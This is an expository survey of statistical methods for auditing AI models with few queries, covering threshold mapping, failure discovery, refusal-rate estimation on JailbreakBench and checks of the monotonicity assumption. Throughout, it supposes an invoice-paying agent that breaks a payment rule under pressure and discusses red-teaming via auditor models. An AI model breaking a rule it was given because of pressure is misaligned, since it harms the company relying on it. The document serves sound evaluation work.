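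The invoice auditor could treat pressure as the intensity and payment size as the context. She would get a curve showing, for each payment size, the pressure at which the agent breaks the rule half the time. She would not have to assume that the agent is either more or less careful with large payments.

Owen and colleagues tested the method on simulated observers in two dimensions, where it had to find the boundary at 75% detection. They used 24 surfaces built from four typical patterns of age-related hearing, each with six degrees of noise, and two harder surfaces of their own. Each simulated experiment had 150 trials, of which the first five were evenly spread and the rest were adaptive.

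Level-set estimation was usually the best or tied for best at finding this boundary. In some hearing simulations, it needed well under 50 trials to match what a rival method achieved in 150. The rival chose queries by expected information gain about the whole surface, so it placed many of them far from the boundary, but it estimated the rest of the surface better. Concentrating all queries on the 50% boundary is therefore risky if an auditor might later want the 10% boundary too.

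Surprisingly, requiring detection to rise with intensity made little difference. Owen and colleagues suspect that this pattern was easy to learn from the data, since large parts of each surface had detection rates near 0 or 1. The flexible surrogate had a much larger advantage over an older model in which context could only shift the curve along the intensity scale. On the hardest surface, the older model queried only the edges of the space and found no boundary. But it did better than the flexible surrogate on the simplest hearing pattern, where the threshold was almost the same at every pitch.

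### Looking ahead, and knowing when to stop

The straddle rule uses only what the auditor currently knows about each input. A look-ahead rule, such as Psi, uses predictions of how the map would change after each possible answer. A local look-ahead rule counts only the change at the queried input, while a global one adds up the changes across the whole space. Letham and colleagues derived exact formulas for these calculations when the answers are yes or no. Choosing a query generally took less than a second.

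They compared the rules on artificial test problems with two, six and eight dimensions, repeating each experiment 280 times. In two dimensions, every boundary-seeking rule beat evenly spread queries, and the straddle was among the best. In eight dimensions, the straddle and the local rules did worse than evenly spread queries. Global rules were the most reliable in high dimensions. The results were similar in simulations based on 1,000 judgments that one of the researchers had made about visual patterns varying in eight properties.

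The straddle and the local rules failed because they kept querying the edges of the space, where a Gaussian process is most uncertain. In the six-dimensional problem, one local rule placed 99% of its queries near an edge, compared with 47% for evenly spread queries. Yes-or-no answers make the problem worse because they are so noisy that uncertainty at the edges shrinks slowly, and the rules keep returning there. At a success rate of 75%, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the rates in these detection tasks range only from 0.5 to 1.

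Letham and colleagues conclude that tests of a boundary-seeking method should always compare it with random or evenly spread queries. This matters for an auditor with many features and few queries, because a sophisticated rule could do worse than either of these simpler methods. One of the successful global rules suits an auditor who wants to report how much of the input space is unsafe, because it chooses the query whose answer would most change the estimated size of the unsafe region.

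She also has to decide when the map is accurate enough to stop. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for a finite list of candidate inputs. The auditor sets a margin around the target, and either classification counts as correct for an input whose true value falls within it. For each candidate, she calculates the probabilities that its true value is above the target, below the target, and outside the margin, and takes the smallest of the three. She stops when these smallest probabilities add up to no more than, say, 5%. The chance that every classification is correct, to within the margin, is then at least 95%.

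This standard is hard to meet, because the smallest probabilities must average at most 0.05% with 100 candidates and at most 0.0005% with 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the surrogate is right and that each measurement is a number with Gaussian noise, such as a physical property of a silicon ingot, which Ishibashi and colleagues used as one of their test cases. An audit with 400 yes-or-no answers will probably run out of queries before it meets the standard. The sum is still worth reporting because, if the surrogate is right, it puts an upper limit on the chance that the map contains an error.

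### Prompts have no natural coordinates

Document length and the number of distractors are both numeric, so the distance between two inputs is easy to define. Most prompts have no such coordinates, so researchers often get them from an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used embeddings to map mathematical ability. A language model divided mathematics into 78 skills in ten areas and wrote an average of 109 problems for each skill. The researchers embedded each skill's description as 512 numbers, then reduced these to two coordinates that place the skill on a map. A Gaussian process can then predict a model's score on an untested skill from its scores on nearby ones.

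Skills from the same area formed clusters on the map, which shows that nearby skills have similar topics. Afkanpour and colleagues present this as evidence that the embedding preserves meaning. But the surrogate relies on nearby skills having similar scores. The clusters don't establish this, because a model can be good at one kind of algebra problem and bad at another.

The gap between meaning and behavior may be wider in a safety audit. "The supplier has confirmed the new bank details" and "the supplier has not confirmed the new bank details" differ by one word and would probably have similar embeddings, but a careful agent should pay only in the first case. Prompts with the same meaning can also produce different behavior, as Schwager and colleagues' equivalent prompts did.

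An auditor can check the premise with her own data. She hides some of the answers, has the surrogate predict them from the rest, and compares its accuracy with that of a constant guess at the average failure rate. If the surrogate does no better, she should not trust its boundary. She can also avoid embeddings by varying a few chosen features, such as how practical a request is and how benign its framing is. The boundary is then easier to interpret, though it doesn't show how features she left out affect failure.

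### ProEval: coordinates from other models

Two questions can also count as similar if the same models tend to fail both. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an evaluation system from Google DeepMind. The system starts with earlier models' results on the same questions. It uses the average failure rate on each question as the surrogate's initial prediction, and the covariance between questions instead of a distance-based kernel.

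For example, suppose four earlier models have answered questions A, B and C. Two failed both A and B, and the other two passed both. One model from each pair failed C. If a new model fails A, the surrogate raises the new model's predicted chance of failing B and leaves its predicted chance of failing C at 50%, without anyone having to know what the questions have in common.

ProEval aims to estimate the average failure rate and to find failures. To estimate the average, it uses Bayesian quadrature, which combines the surrogate's predictions for all the questions, including those the new model has not answered. It selects the questions that most reduce the uncertainty of this average. The formula for that uncertainty does not depend on the answers, so ProEval can select all the questions in advance and run them in parallel. This part of the system is therefore a fixed design, although it uses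 earlier models' results.

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, reasoning, law, images and safety. In the safety sets, a failure meant the model's judgment of a text or image disagreed with human ratings, so these results do not measure how safely the models behave. On four of the nine sets, ProEval often needed only one or two questions to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate to within 1 percentage point, while other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval.

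That comparison counts the questions until the estimate comes within a point of the known answer. A real auditor doesn't know the answer, so she can't tell when she has reached that point. The errors at a fixed budget are more useful to her. These are the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, when each method used 1% of the questions, which is between 7 and 20:

| Question set | Random sample | Other models' scores, random questions | Other models' scores, selected questions | Embeddings only, new question set |
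|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| DICES (safety ratings) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 26.0 |

On StrategyQA, most of the improvement came from the other models' scores, and the choice of questions added little. The choice of questions mattered more on the law questions. The figures for selected questions and for embeddings come from single runs, while the others are averages over five runs, so small differences mean little.

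The last column shows how ProEval did when it had no earlier results for the questions and had to rely on embeddings. It beat random sampling on six of the nine sets but did much worse on DICES and StrategyQA. This is direct evidence that nearness in an embedding is an unreliable guide to behavior. In a small preliminary comparison of four embedding models, larger embeddings tended to give smaller errors.

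### Finding failures with ProEval

For its other objective, ProEval looks for questions that the new model will probably fail. Among these, it picks the one whose score is most uncertain, to avoid repeatedly finding the same kind of failure. It therefore queries inside the likely failure region, whereas level-set estimation would concentrate queries along the edge.

ProEval can pick existing questions or have another model write new ones. The writer sees several questions that the surrogate expects the target to fail and has to imitate their pattern of reasoning. A further version also assigns a topic, to keep the new questions varied. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and Gemini 3 Pro as the writer, the failure rates over 100 questions were:

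| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Existing questions, selected by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, guided by likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New questions, guided by likely failures and a topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

Overall, Huang and colleagues report that the method found about two to five times as many failures. The mathematics results fit that range. For new StrategyQA questions, the advantage was much smaller, and the version with assigned topics found fewer failures than unguided writing. The method did better on some other targets. On GPT-5, for example, a version that also tuned the embeddings found failures in 18.9% of new StrategyQA questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided writing.

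Faulty questions can inflate these rates. The researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 10% of them wrongly. They argue that the true failure rate is at least as high as the reported one, because the target also failed on those questions or used flawed reasoning. But some questions have no good answer, such as a published failure in which 85 jelly beans are left to split equally between two bowls. Auditors should read the failures before reporting them, especially since guided writing is meant to produce difficult and unusual questions.

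### When the new model is unlike the old ones

ProEval's estimates depend on the new model failing in roughly the same places as earlier ones, and the earlier results are misleading when it doesn't. For Gemma 3 12B, an outlier among the tested models, the estimated failure rate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.3 points for a random sample of the same size.

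To prevent this, ProEval groups models by their results on other question sets and uses only the earlier models in the new model's group. If there are fewer than three, it gives no estimate, which happened in 17 of 78 experiments. In the other 61, the average error was 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 points for the same grouping without this minimum. But part of that improvement comes from leaving out hard cases, and using all the earlier models without grouping had an average error of 2.8 points across all 78 experiments.

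The safeguard also needs the new model's results on other question sets. When Huang and colleagues simulated a model with no earlier results, they used all the other models without grouping them. An auditor with a new model would therefore have to use some of her queries on a reference set before she could apply the abstention rule. Even then, models that are similar in mathematics might not behave similarly under pressure.

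The estimates are provably unbiased if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the old models' scores. As with IMBUE, borrowing earlier results is safest between similar checkpoints. It is riskier when a company has changed its safety training, because the auditor then wants to know how the new model differs from the old ones.

### Mapping a boundary and discovering failures

In automated failure discovery, an auditor model writes scenarios, reads the target's answers and revises its approach until the target fails. These auditors have found many kinds of failure in language models, including some that the auditors' designers did not specify in advance. They can search through situations that nobody has devised a scale for, and they don't need a surrogate.

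However, their output is a collection of examples, from which the auditor cannot determine a boundary. If an auditor model reports 50 failures on documents of 80,000 words, the target may also fail at 20,000 words. The auditor model may have kept writing long documents only because earlier ones had produced failures. Mapping a boundary also requires cases in which the target succeeds, and a search that rewards only failures may collect few of them.

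The two methods work well in sequence. Suppose an auditor model finds a failure on an 80,000-word document with 14 distractors. The human auditor can then shorten the document and remove distractors in steps, using level-set estimation to find where the failures stop. She takes her dimensions from an observed failure and needs only two to begin with.

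## Estimating how often a behavior occurs

A threshold describes how much pressure the invoice agent can withstand. The company using the agent may care more about how many payments will break the rule, which also depends on how often pressure occurs. Suppose 97% of invoices arrive at pressure level 1, 2% at level 7 and 1% at level 10. If the curve is logistic with its 50% point at level 7 and a slope of 1, the agent breaks the rule on about 2.2% of invoices. If invoices at levels 7 and 10 became twice as common, the rate would rise to about 4.1% with no change in the threshold.

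A rate is an average over a stated distribution of inputs:

*R* = *w*₁*θ*₁ + *w*₂*θ*₂ + …

Here *θ*ᵢ is the probability of the behavior on input *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that input's share of the distribution. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so the auditor doesn't have to place them on a scale or assume monotonicity. She still has to assume that the answers are independent and that the model stays the same.

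Most research on choosing queries for language models concerns rates or average scores, so the best evidence of real savings in queries comes from this work. To compare methods, researchers usually simulate audits by replaying many answers recorded in advance from real models.

Choosing queries can only help if the inputs differ. Suppose the auditor has a fixed list of tasks and can repeat each one. If she knew every *θ*ᵢ, she would get the most precise average by running each task in proportion to *s*ᵢ = √(*θ*ᵢ(1 − *θ*ᵢ)). Compared with running all tasks equally often, this saves a fraction

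1 − (mean of *s*)² / (mean of *s*²)

of the queries. If the agent fails 1% of the time on nine tenths of the tasks and 50% of the time on the rest, the saving is 43%. If it fails equally often on every task, the saving is zero. An adaptive design has to learn the *θ*ᵢ as it goes, so it saves somewhat less.

### Counting the prompts a model handles reliably

An average pass rate may not show how reliable a model is on each prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a cutoff, such as 90%. In a single run on 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 correctly. Repeated runs showed that it probably answers only about six of the 27 correctly more than 90% of the time.

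Their method works as follows:

1. Give each prompt a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the possible pass rates from 0 to 1, with parameters *α* and *β*.
2. After *r* passes in *n* queries, update the parameters to *α* + *r* and *β* + *n* − *r*.
3. For each prompt, calculate the probability *γ* that its pass rate is at or below the cutoff. The variance of the count is the sum of *γ*(1 − *γ*) over all prompts.
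4. Query the prompt for which one more answer should reduce *γ*(1 − *γ*) the most on average.

For example, suppose the cutoff is 90% and every pass rate is equally likely at the start. After *n* passes in a row, *γ* is 0.9^(*n* + 1), so the auditor needs 28 straight passes to be 95% sure that the pass rate is above the cutoff. But if the model fails the first two queries, the chance that its pass rate is above 90% is only 0.1%, so she can abandon the prompt and use her remaining queries elsewhere.

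Kher and colleagues compared this with querying every prompt equally often. They replayed stored answers 1,000 times for each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as a pass | Cutoff | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 web-search questions | Correct answer | 90% | 43–44% |
| ALFWorld | 15 simulated household tasks | Task completed | 90% | 43–44% |
| MT-Bench | 80 general requests | A judge model prefers GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1 nano | 75% | Over 50% |
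| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests | Refusal | 95% | Almost none |

On GAIA, the adaptive method needed 216 queries (about eight per question) to reach an average error of half a question, while equal allocation needed 378 (about 14 per question). In a stricter comparison, which required the adaptive method to reach equal allocation's final error and stay there, it used 40% fewer queries on GAIA, 47% fewer on ALFWorld and 48% fewer on MT-Bench.

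The size of these savings depends on the reference value used to measure error. Kher and colleagues mainly used the estimate their own model gives after seeing every stored answer. By that measure, after ten queries per prompt, equal allocation had 3.4 times the adaptive method's error on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead used a count of the prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the cutoff, those ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02, while the MT-Bench ratio hardly changed (1.41 and 1.39). The GAIA and ALFWorld counts are noisy because each task has only 20 stored runs, which partly explains the fall. The results on these two agent benchmarks therefore show that the method quickly reaches the estimate that all 20 runs would give, but they are much weaker evidence that it gets closer to the truth.

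### Why JailbreakBench showed no saving

GPT-4o mini refused about 95 of the 100 harmful requests almost every time. With the uniform starting distribution used above, it takes 58 straight refusals to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate is above a 95% cutoff. Almost every request needs about that many queries, so an adaptive rule gains little by choosing which request to test next.

At a cutoff of 80%, 13 straight refusals are enough to settle a request, so the method can quickly finish the easy requests and concentrate on the few with uncertain refusal rates. Kher and colleagues found savings of 54% to 84% on the same benchmark for cutoffs of 80% or below. In their simulations, too, adaptive querying gave no advantage when all prompts had the same pass rate, but it helped considerably when half of them passed almost always and the other half passed 75% of the time.

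Safety audits will often resemble JailbreakBench, because a well-trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests. An auditor who wants strong evidence that a model refuses each of 100 requests at least 95% of the time needs about 5,800 queries, regardless of their order. Lowering the cutoff reduces the number of queries but also weakens her conclusion.

She should also look at the prompt the model refuses least often. There is a 90% probability that at least one JailbreakBench request had a refusal rate below 2%. An attacker can choose that request every time, so the high average refusal rate offers little protection.

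The method can also compare two models or checkpoints. It sends both the same prompts, choosing those expected to most reduce uncertainty about the difference between them. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 queries per model, it identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation.

### Removing the bias of informative queries

An auditor may not be able to run every task in a large pool even once. She learns more from tasks on which failure is plausible, but if she favors them, the average failure rate in her runs won't match the rate across the pool. Suppose the agent fails half the time on 100 risky tasks and 2% of the time on the 900 others, so the true rate across all 1,000 is 6.8%. If she spends half her queries on the risky tasks and half on the others, about 26% of her runs will be failures.

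She can remove this bias by weighting the results. Risky tasks make up 10% of the pool but 50% of her queries, so each of their results gets a weight of 0.2. The other results get a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The expected weighted average is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.8 = 0.068,

which is the true rate. It also has about 40% less variance than the average from a random sample of the same size.

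Active testing applies this idea when the selection probabilities change during the test. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a weight for the *m*th result of

1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1),

where *N* is the size of the pool, *M* is the total number of inputs selected, and *q* is the probability with which the auditor selected this input from those that remained. Under random sampling, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. A less likely selection gets a larger weight.

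The correction works only if every remaining input has some chance of selection. If she always picks the input with the highest predicted failure rate, weighting can't correct the average. Very small probabilities are also risky, because an unexpected failure then gets a very large weight. She can limit this risk by selecting half of her queries at random from the whole pool, which keeps the weights to about 2 or less.

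Berrada and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks. Their surrogate was another language model that saw a few labeled examples in its prompt. It predicted the target's loss on each text, which is large when the target gives the correct label a low probability. They then selected texts with a probability proportional to the predicted loss. Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error in the estimated average loss was a median of 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method saves roughly a third of the labels.

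The standard version saves labels rather than queries. The target first answers every input in the pool, and people then supply the correct answers for only some of them. That would suit an audit with cheap runs and expensive expert judges. Berrada and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a pool that already had labels and a surrogate that chose which inputs to run. This beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the other.

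Wrong labels caused the clearest failure. On a set of film-review sentences, the large surrogate did poorly when used to evaluate an equally large target. Of the 45 sentences with the highest loss, 75% had a wrong label. A mislabeled sentence is unlikely to be selected when both models confidently agree on the right answer, but if it is selected, it produces a large loss and gets a large weight. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. An auditor should therefore check surprising failures by hand before weighting them.

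### Measuring a gap between groups

An auditor may want to know whether a model works better for one group of people than for another. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a statistic called AUC. For a toxicity detector, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

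The BAFA method starts with a small sample balanced across groups and labels. It then trains two small language models, called surrogates, to reproduce the scores observed so far to within a set tolerance, while pushing one toward the largest possible gap and the other toward the smallest. These two gaps are the upper and lower bounds, and their midpoint is the estimate. BAFA next queries the inputs on which the surrogates disagree most and retrains both surrogates.

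Hartmann and colleagues ran two case studies, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts and 20 repetitions. In one, they audited a toxicity detector they had deliberately biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In the other, GPT-4.1 mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was about 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries each method needed to bring its average error below a target. The middle column is for surrogates whose queries came from a balanced random sample.

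| Audit and target error | Balanced random sample | Surrogates, random queries | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Toxicity, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Occupations, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Occupations, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

For the strict target on the toxicity detector, BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than the random sample. Most of the reduction came from the surrogates, which alone cut the number of queries by a factor of 13. Choosing the queries cut it by a further factor of about three. In the occupation audit, that further factor was only 1.5. The figure of 41 is imprecise because the 95% interval for the random sample runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

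The toxicity detector was itself a small model of the same type as the surrogates, which probably made it easy to imitate. GPT-4.1 mini is a better guide to what an outside auditor would face. On that model, BAFA did worse than the random sample for the first 100 to 120 queries. After 250 queries, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.043 for the random sample. But an error of 0.022 is about as large as the smaller gaps in that audit. The looser target of 0.05 is larger than any of the gaps, so an auditor could meet it by reporting no gap.

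BAFA also requires correct labels and group membership for the whole pool, and repeated training on graphics processors. It needs fewer queries to the audited model, but the audit takes more work to prepare and run.

### Adaptive tests with calibrated questions

Educational testing has a long tradition of giving stronger students harder questions. The underlying statistical model, item response theory, gives the probability that a model with ability *A* answers a question correctly as

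*p* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *F*(*b*(*A* − *d*)),

where *d* is the question's difficulty, *b* its slope and *g* its guess rate. This is the psychometric function with ability in place of the stimulus level and no lapses. Researchers estimate each question's *d*, *b* and *g* from the results of many earlier models. They can then estimate a new model's ability from a few well-chosen questions and convert it into an expected score on the whole benchmark.

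Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a system of this kind called ATLAS, using results from more than 3,000 models. It picks at random among the five most informative questions, updates the ability estimate, and stops when the standard error is small enough. Every model answers at least 30 questions. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 questions, ATLAS needed an average of 41. These are the errors in the estimated score:

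| Benchmark | 100 random questions | ATLAS | Questions ATLAS used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 4.9 points | 4.8 points | 70 |
| TruthfulQA | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 48 |
| HellaSwag | 2.4 points | 2.0 points | 41 |

The paper reports that ATLAS uses up to 90% fewer questions than the whole benchmark. But an auditor could get a score this precise by asking 100 random questions, and ATLAS uses between 30% and 59% fewer questions than that.

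Better scoring and better choice of questions contribute different things. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated them in tests on checkpoints of six models during training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark for the same skill. They also measured how much the score jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Lower is better for both, and these are the results with 50 questions:

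| Method | Rank distance | Variation between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain score | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Chosen questions, ability estimate | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Estimating ability improved rank agreement more than choosing questions did, but choosing questions accounted for most of the reduction in variation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the full method beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many questions. It also selected fewer mislabeled questions, averaging 0.01 per 100 compared with 0.75 for random selection. Mislabeled questions tend to have shallow slopes, so they provide little information about ability.

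These tests assume that questions keep their difficulty when new models arrive. Li and colleagues checked this on ARC, a science benchmark, by calibrating the questions on models released before May 2024 and testing on later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126, and the error in the estimated score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. When they left one family of models out of the calibration, the score error also rose to 4.4 points.

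Hofmann and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that calibration can't measure the difficulty of a question that none of the earlier models could answer. All such questions get about the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a much stronger model quickly reaches these questions and can no longer rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on only 102 models and recommend regular updates.

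As with ProEval, relying on earlier models is riskier for safety behavior, because a new model could answer a request that most of them refused. ATLAS also discards questions that earlier models answered correctly more than 95% of the time, because such questions hardly distinguish between models. In a safety audit, a failure on one of these questions might be the most important result.

### Using earlier scores without an ability scale

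*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a single ability. Like ProEval, it uses earlier models' scores to predict which questions a new model will answer similarly. It groups questions on which all the earlier models had identical scores, then estimates the new model's performance on each group. It next asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the overall score. It stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a width the auditor sets in advance.

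If many questions share the same earlier scores, BayesAME chooses at random. With three earlier models and right-or-wrong scores, for example, there are only eight possible patterns, so hundreds of questions may look identical. As with JailbreakBench, the available data give no reason to prefer one question over another. In the main comparison, which used half of the available earlier models, BayesAME chose at random on three of the six benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, and on a fourth when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones. Using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores distinguishes questions more finely, and it also made the estimates much more accurate.

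Earlier researchers had questioned whether choosing questions works better than sampling them randomly when the new model is stronger than the earlier models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested this by using the ten best models as targets, discarding the next 20%, and learning only from weaker ones. BayesAME still had lower error than the average of a random sample, and its advantage grew with the number of earlier models. Choosing questions helped when the earlier models' scores distinguished between them. Otherwise, the improvement came from using those scores to predict the answers to the remaining questions.

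BayesAME treats each question's score as fixed, so its interval shrinks to zero after the model has answered every question once. But an agent's results vary between runs, so the auditor would still be uncertain about the agent's average rate.

### When only a few queries carry the signal

Targeting reduces the number of queries most when the auditor can recognize uninformative inputs in advance. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use this to test whether a model's training data included a particular set of documents. They ask the model to continue a document from a chosen position, once with no added context and once after excerpts from similar documents. The excerpts tend to improve next-token prediction if the document is new to the model and to interfere with it if the model has memorized the document.

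The excerpts changed whether the prediction was correct at only about 10% of positions. Only these positions are informative, because the audit's score is the share of these changes in which a correct prediction became wrong. If a fraction *ρ* of positions is informative, a random sample must be about 1/*ρ* times as large as a sample of only informative positions, which is ten times as large here. Identifying the informative positions exactly would require querying them, so Lau and colleagues chose positions where the document shared a sequence of tokens with the excerpts. This took about a third as many queries as choosing positions at random. The rule depends only on the texts, so all the positions can be chosen in advance, as in a fixed design.

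Each audit used 100 documents, 16 positions per document and two queries per position, for a total of at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for earlier black-box methods. It did not work on the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and the results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older datasets from new ones.

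The invoice auditor can use the same principle. Suppose that only 10% of tasks tempt the agent to break the rule, and that it breaks the rule on half of those. A random sample of 400 tasks estimates the overall rate of 5% with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If she runs 400 tempting tasks instead and multiplies the result by their 10% share, the standard error falls to 0.25 points. She can find that share by reading the tasks, without any queries. But this estimate assumes that the agent never breaks the rule on the other tasks, so she should run some of those as a check.

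### What the methods save

The savings below are in different units, and each depends on the method it was compared with.

| Source | Target | Baseline | Saving | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kher and colleagues, agent tasks | Number of tasks above a 90% pass rate | Equal queries per task | 43–44% of queries | Nothing beyond the tasks and a way to score them |
| Kher and colleagues, MT-Bench | Number of prompts above a 75% preference rate | Equal queries per prompt | Over 50% of queries | The same |
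| Kher and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Number of prompts above a 95% refusal rate | Equal queries per prompt | Almost none | The same |
| Berrada and colleagues | Average loss | Random sample | 32% lower error for the same number of labels | A surrogate and usually the target's answers to the whole pool |
| Hartmann and colleagues, toxicity | AUC gap to within 0.02 | Balanced random sample | 98% of queries | Labels and groups for about 50,000 texts |
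| Hartmann and colleagues, occupations | AUC gap to within 0.02 | Balanced random sample | 81% of queries | The same |
| Li and colleagues | Benchmark score | 100 random questions | 30–59% of questions for similar error | Results from over 3,000 models |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Ability during training | Random questions on MMLU | Fifty times fewer questions | Results from 102 models |
| Cordero Encinar and colleagues | Benchmark score | Random sample | Lower error, more so with more earlier models | Earlier models' scores on every question |
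| Lau and colleagues | Whether a dataset was in the training data | Random positions | About two thirds of queries | The documents and similar texts |

The invoice auditor has no results from thousands of earlier agents on her tasks and no labeled pool of 50,000 invoices, so the method of Kher and colleagues is the easiest for her to use. If her tasks varied as much as the GAIA questions, 400 adaptive runs could give an estimate about as precise as 700 evenly spread runs would. If the agent obeyed the rule almost every time on every task, the adaptive runs would be about as precise as the same number of evenly spread ones.

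## Does more pressure always mean more of the behavior?

A threshold search saves queries by relying on monotonicity, the assumption that a higher stimulus level never makes the behavior less likely.

Suppose a scale has 12 levels and an agent always behaves the same way at a given level. If it could fail at any combination of levels, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns, and the auditor would have to query every level. Under monotonicity, only 13 patterns are possible, because failures either start at one of the 12 levels and continue to the top or never occur. The auditor can tell these apart with four queries and infer the agent's behavior at the other eight levels.

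Now suppose the agent fails only at levels 3 to 7. An auditor starts a binary search at level 6, where the agent fails, so she moves down. It fails again at level 3 and passes at level 2. She concludes that it fails at every level from 3 up, though it would pass at levels 8 to 12. If she starts at level 9 instead, the agent passes, so she moves up. It also passes at levels 11 and 12, and she concludes that it never fails. The results within each search are consistent, so she has no reason to doubt her conclusion.

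A staircase has the same problem. Its moves keep returning it to the 50% point near level 3, where violations become common, but carry it away from the one near level 7, where they become rare again. If it starts above the band, the agent complies, so the staircase climbs to the top of the scale and stays there however many queries the auditor adds.

### What a wrong assumption costs in simulations

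Some human abilities rise and fall in this way. People perceive depth partly from disparities, the small differences between the images in their two eyes. They can't use a disparity that is too small or too large, so their accuracy rises with disparity and then falls back to chance. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* used this task, with only simulated observers, to test what happens when a method wrongly assumes that accuracy keeps rising.

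The researchers compared six methods with 60, 90 and 120 trials. One was a fixed design with nine disparities. The other five were Bayesian: ZEST, which estimates only the threshold; Psi; Psi-marginal; and two variants, psi-grid and psi-marg-grid, that narrow the range of candidate values as answers come in. The researchers ran each method 2,000 times for each of 13 true thresholds.

Every method had two versions. One assumed an ordinary rising curve *p*. The other allowed a downturn by replacing *p* with

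max(0.5, *p* · *c*), where *c* = min(1, 1 − (*k*/100)(*X* − *d*)).

Here *X* is the disparity, *d* is the disparity at which accuracy starts to fall, and *k* is how steeply it falls. Accuracy can't drop below 0.5, the rate for guessing between two options. When *k* is 0, the curve is the ordinary one.

| Curve the method assumes | Simulated observer | Median bias in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rising only | Rising only | Below 1%, except the fixed design (above 3.5%) |
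| Rising only | With a downturn | Above 4,000% for every method |
| Downturn allowed | Rising only | Below 5% for every method |
| Downturn allowed | With a downturn | Below 5% for every method |

A bias of 4,000% means the estimate is 41 times the true threshold. The researchers capped thresholds at 1,300 arcseconds (about a third of a degree), and they classify observers above that as stereoblind, or unable to perceive depth from disparity. If a method had put every observer at the cap, the bias would have been roughly 4,400%, averaged over thresholds as in the study. The typical estimate was therefore probably at or near the cap, so observers with good depth perception appeared to have none. Similarly, an agent that breaks a rule under moderate pressure but obeys it under extreme pressure could appear never to break it.

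Neither extra trials nor testing the whole scale made much difference. The fixed design covered the full range of disparities, and the Bayesian methods all began with the same 12 disparities, from 2,500 arcseconds down to 20, so they usually had data from both sides of the peak. But a curve that can only rise can't account for errors at large disparities except with a very high threshold. An auditor with a fixed design will therefore notice a downturn only if she looks at the observed rate at each level or fits a curve that can also fall.

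At 120 trials, allowing for a downturn did not measurably worsen the estimates that the two best methods, Psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid, produced for rising observers. Whether or not the methods allowed for a downturn, their bias stayed below 0.5%, and the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15% of the true threshold.

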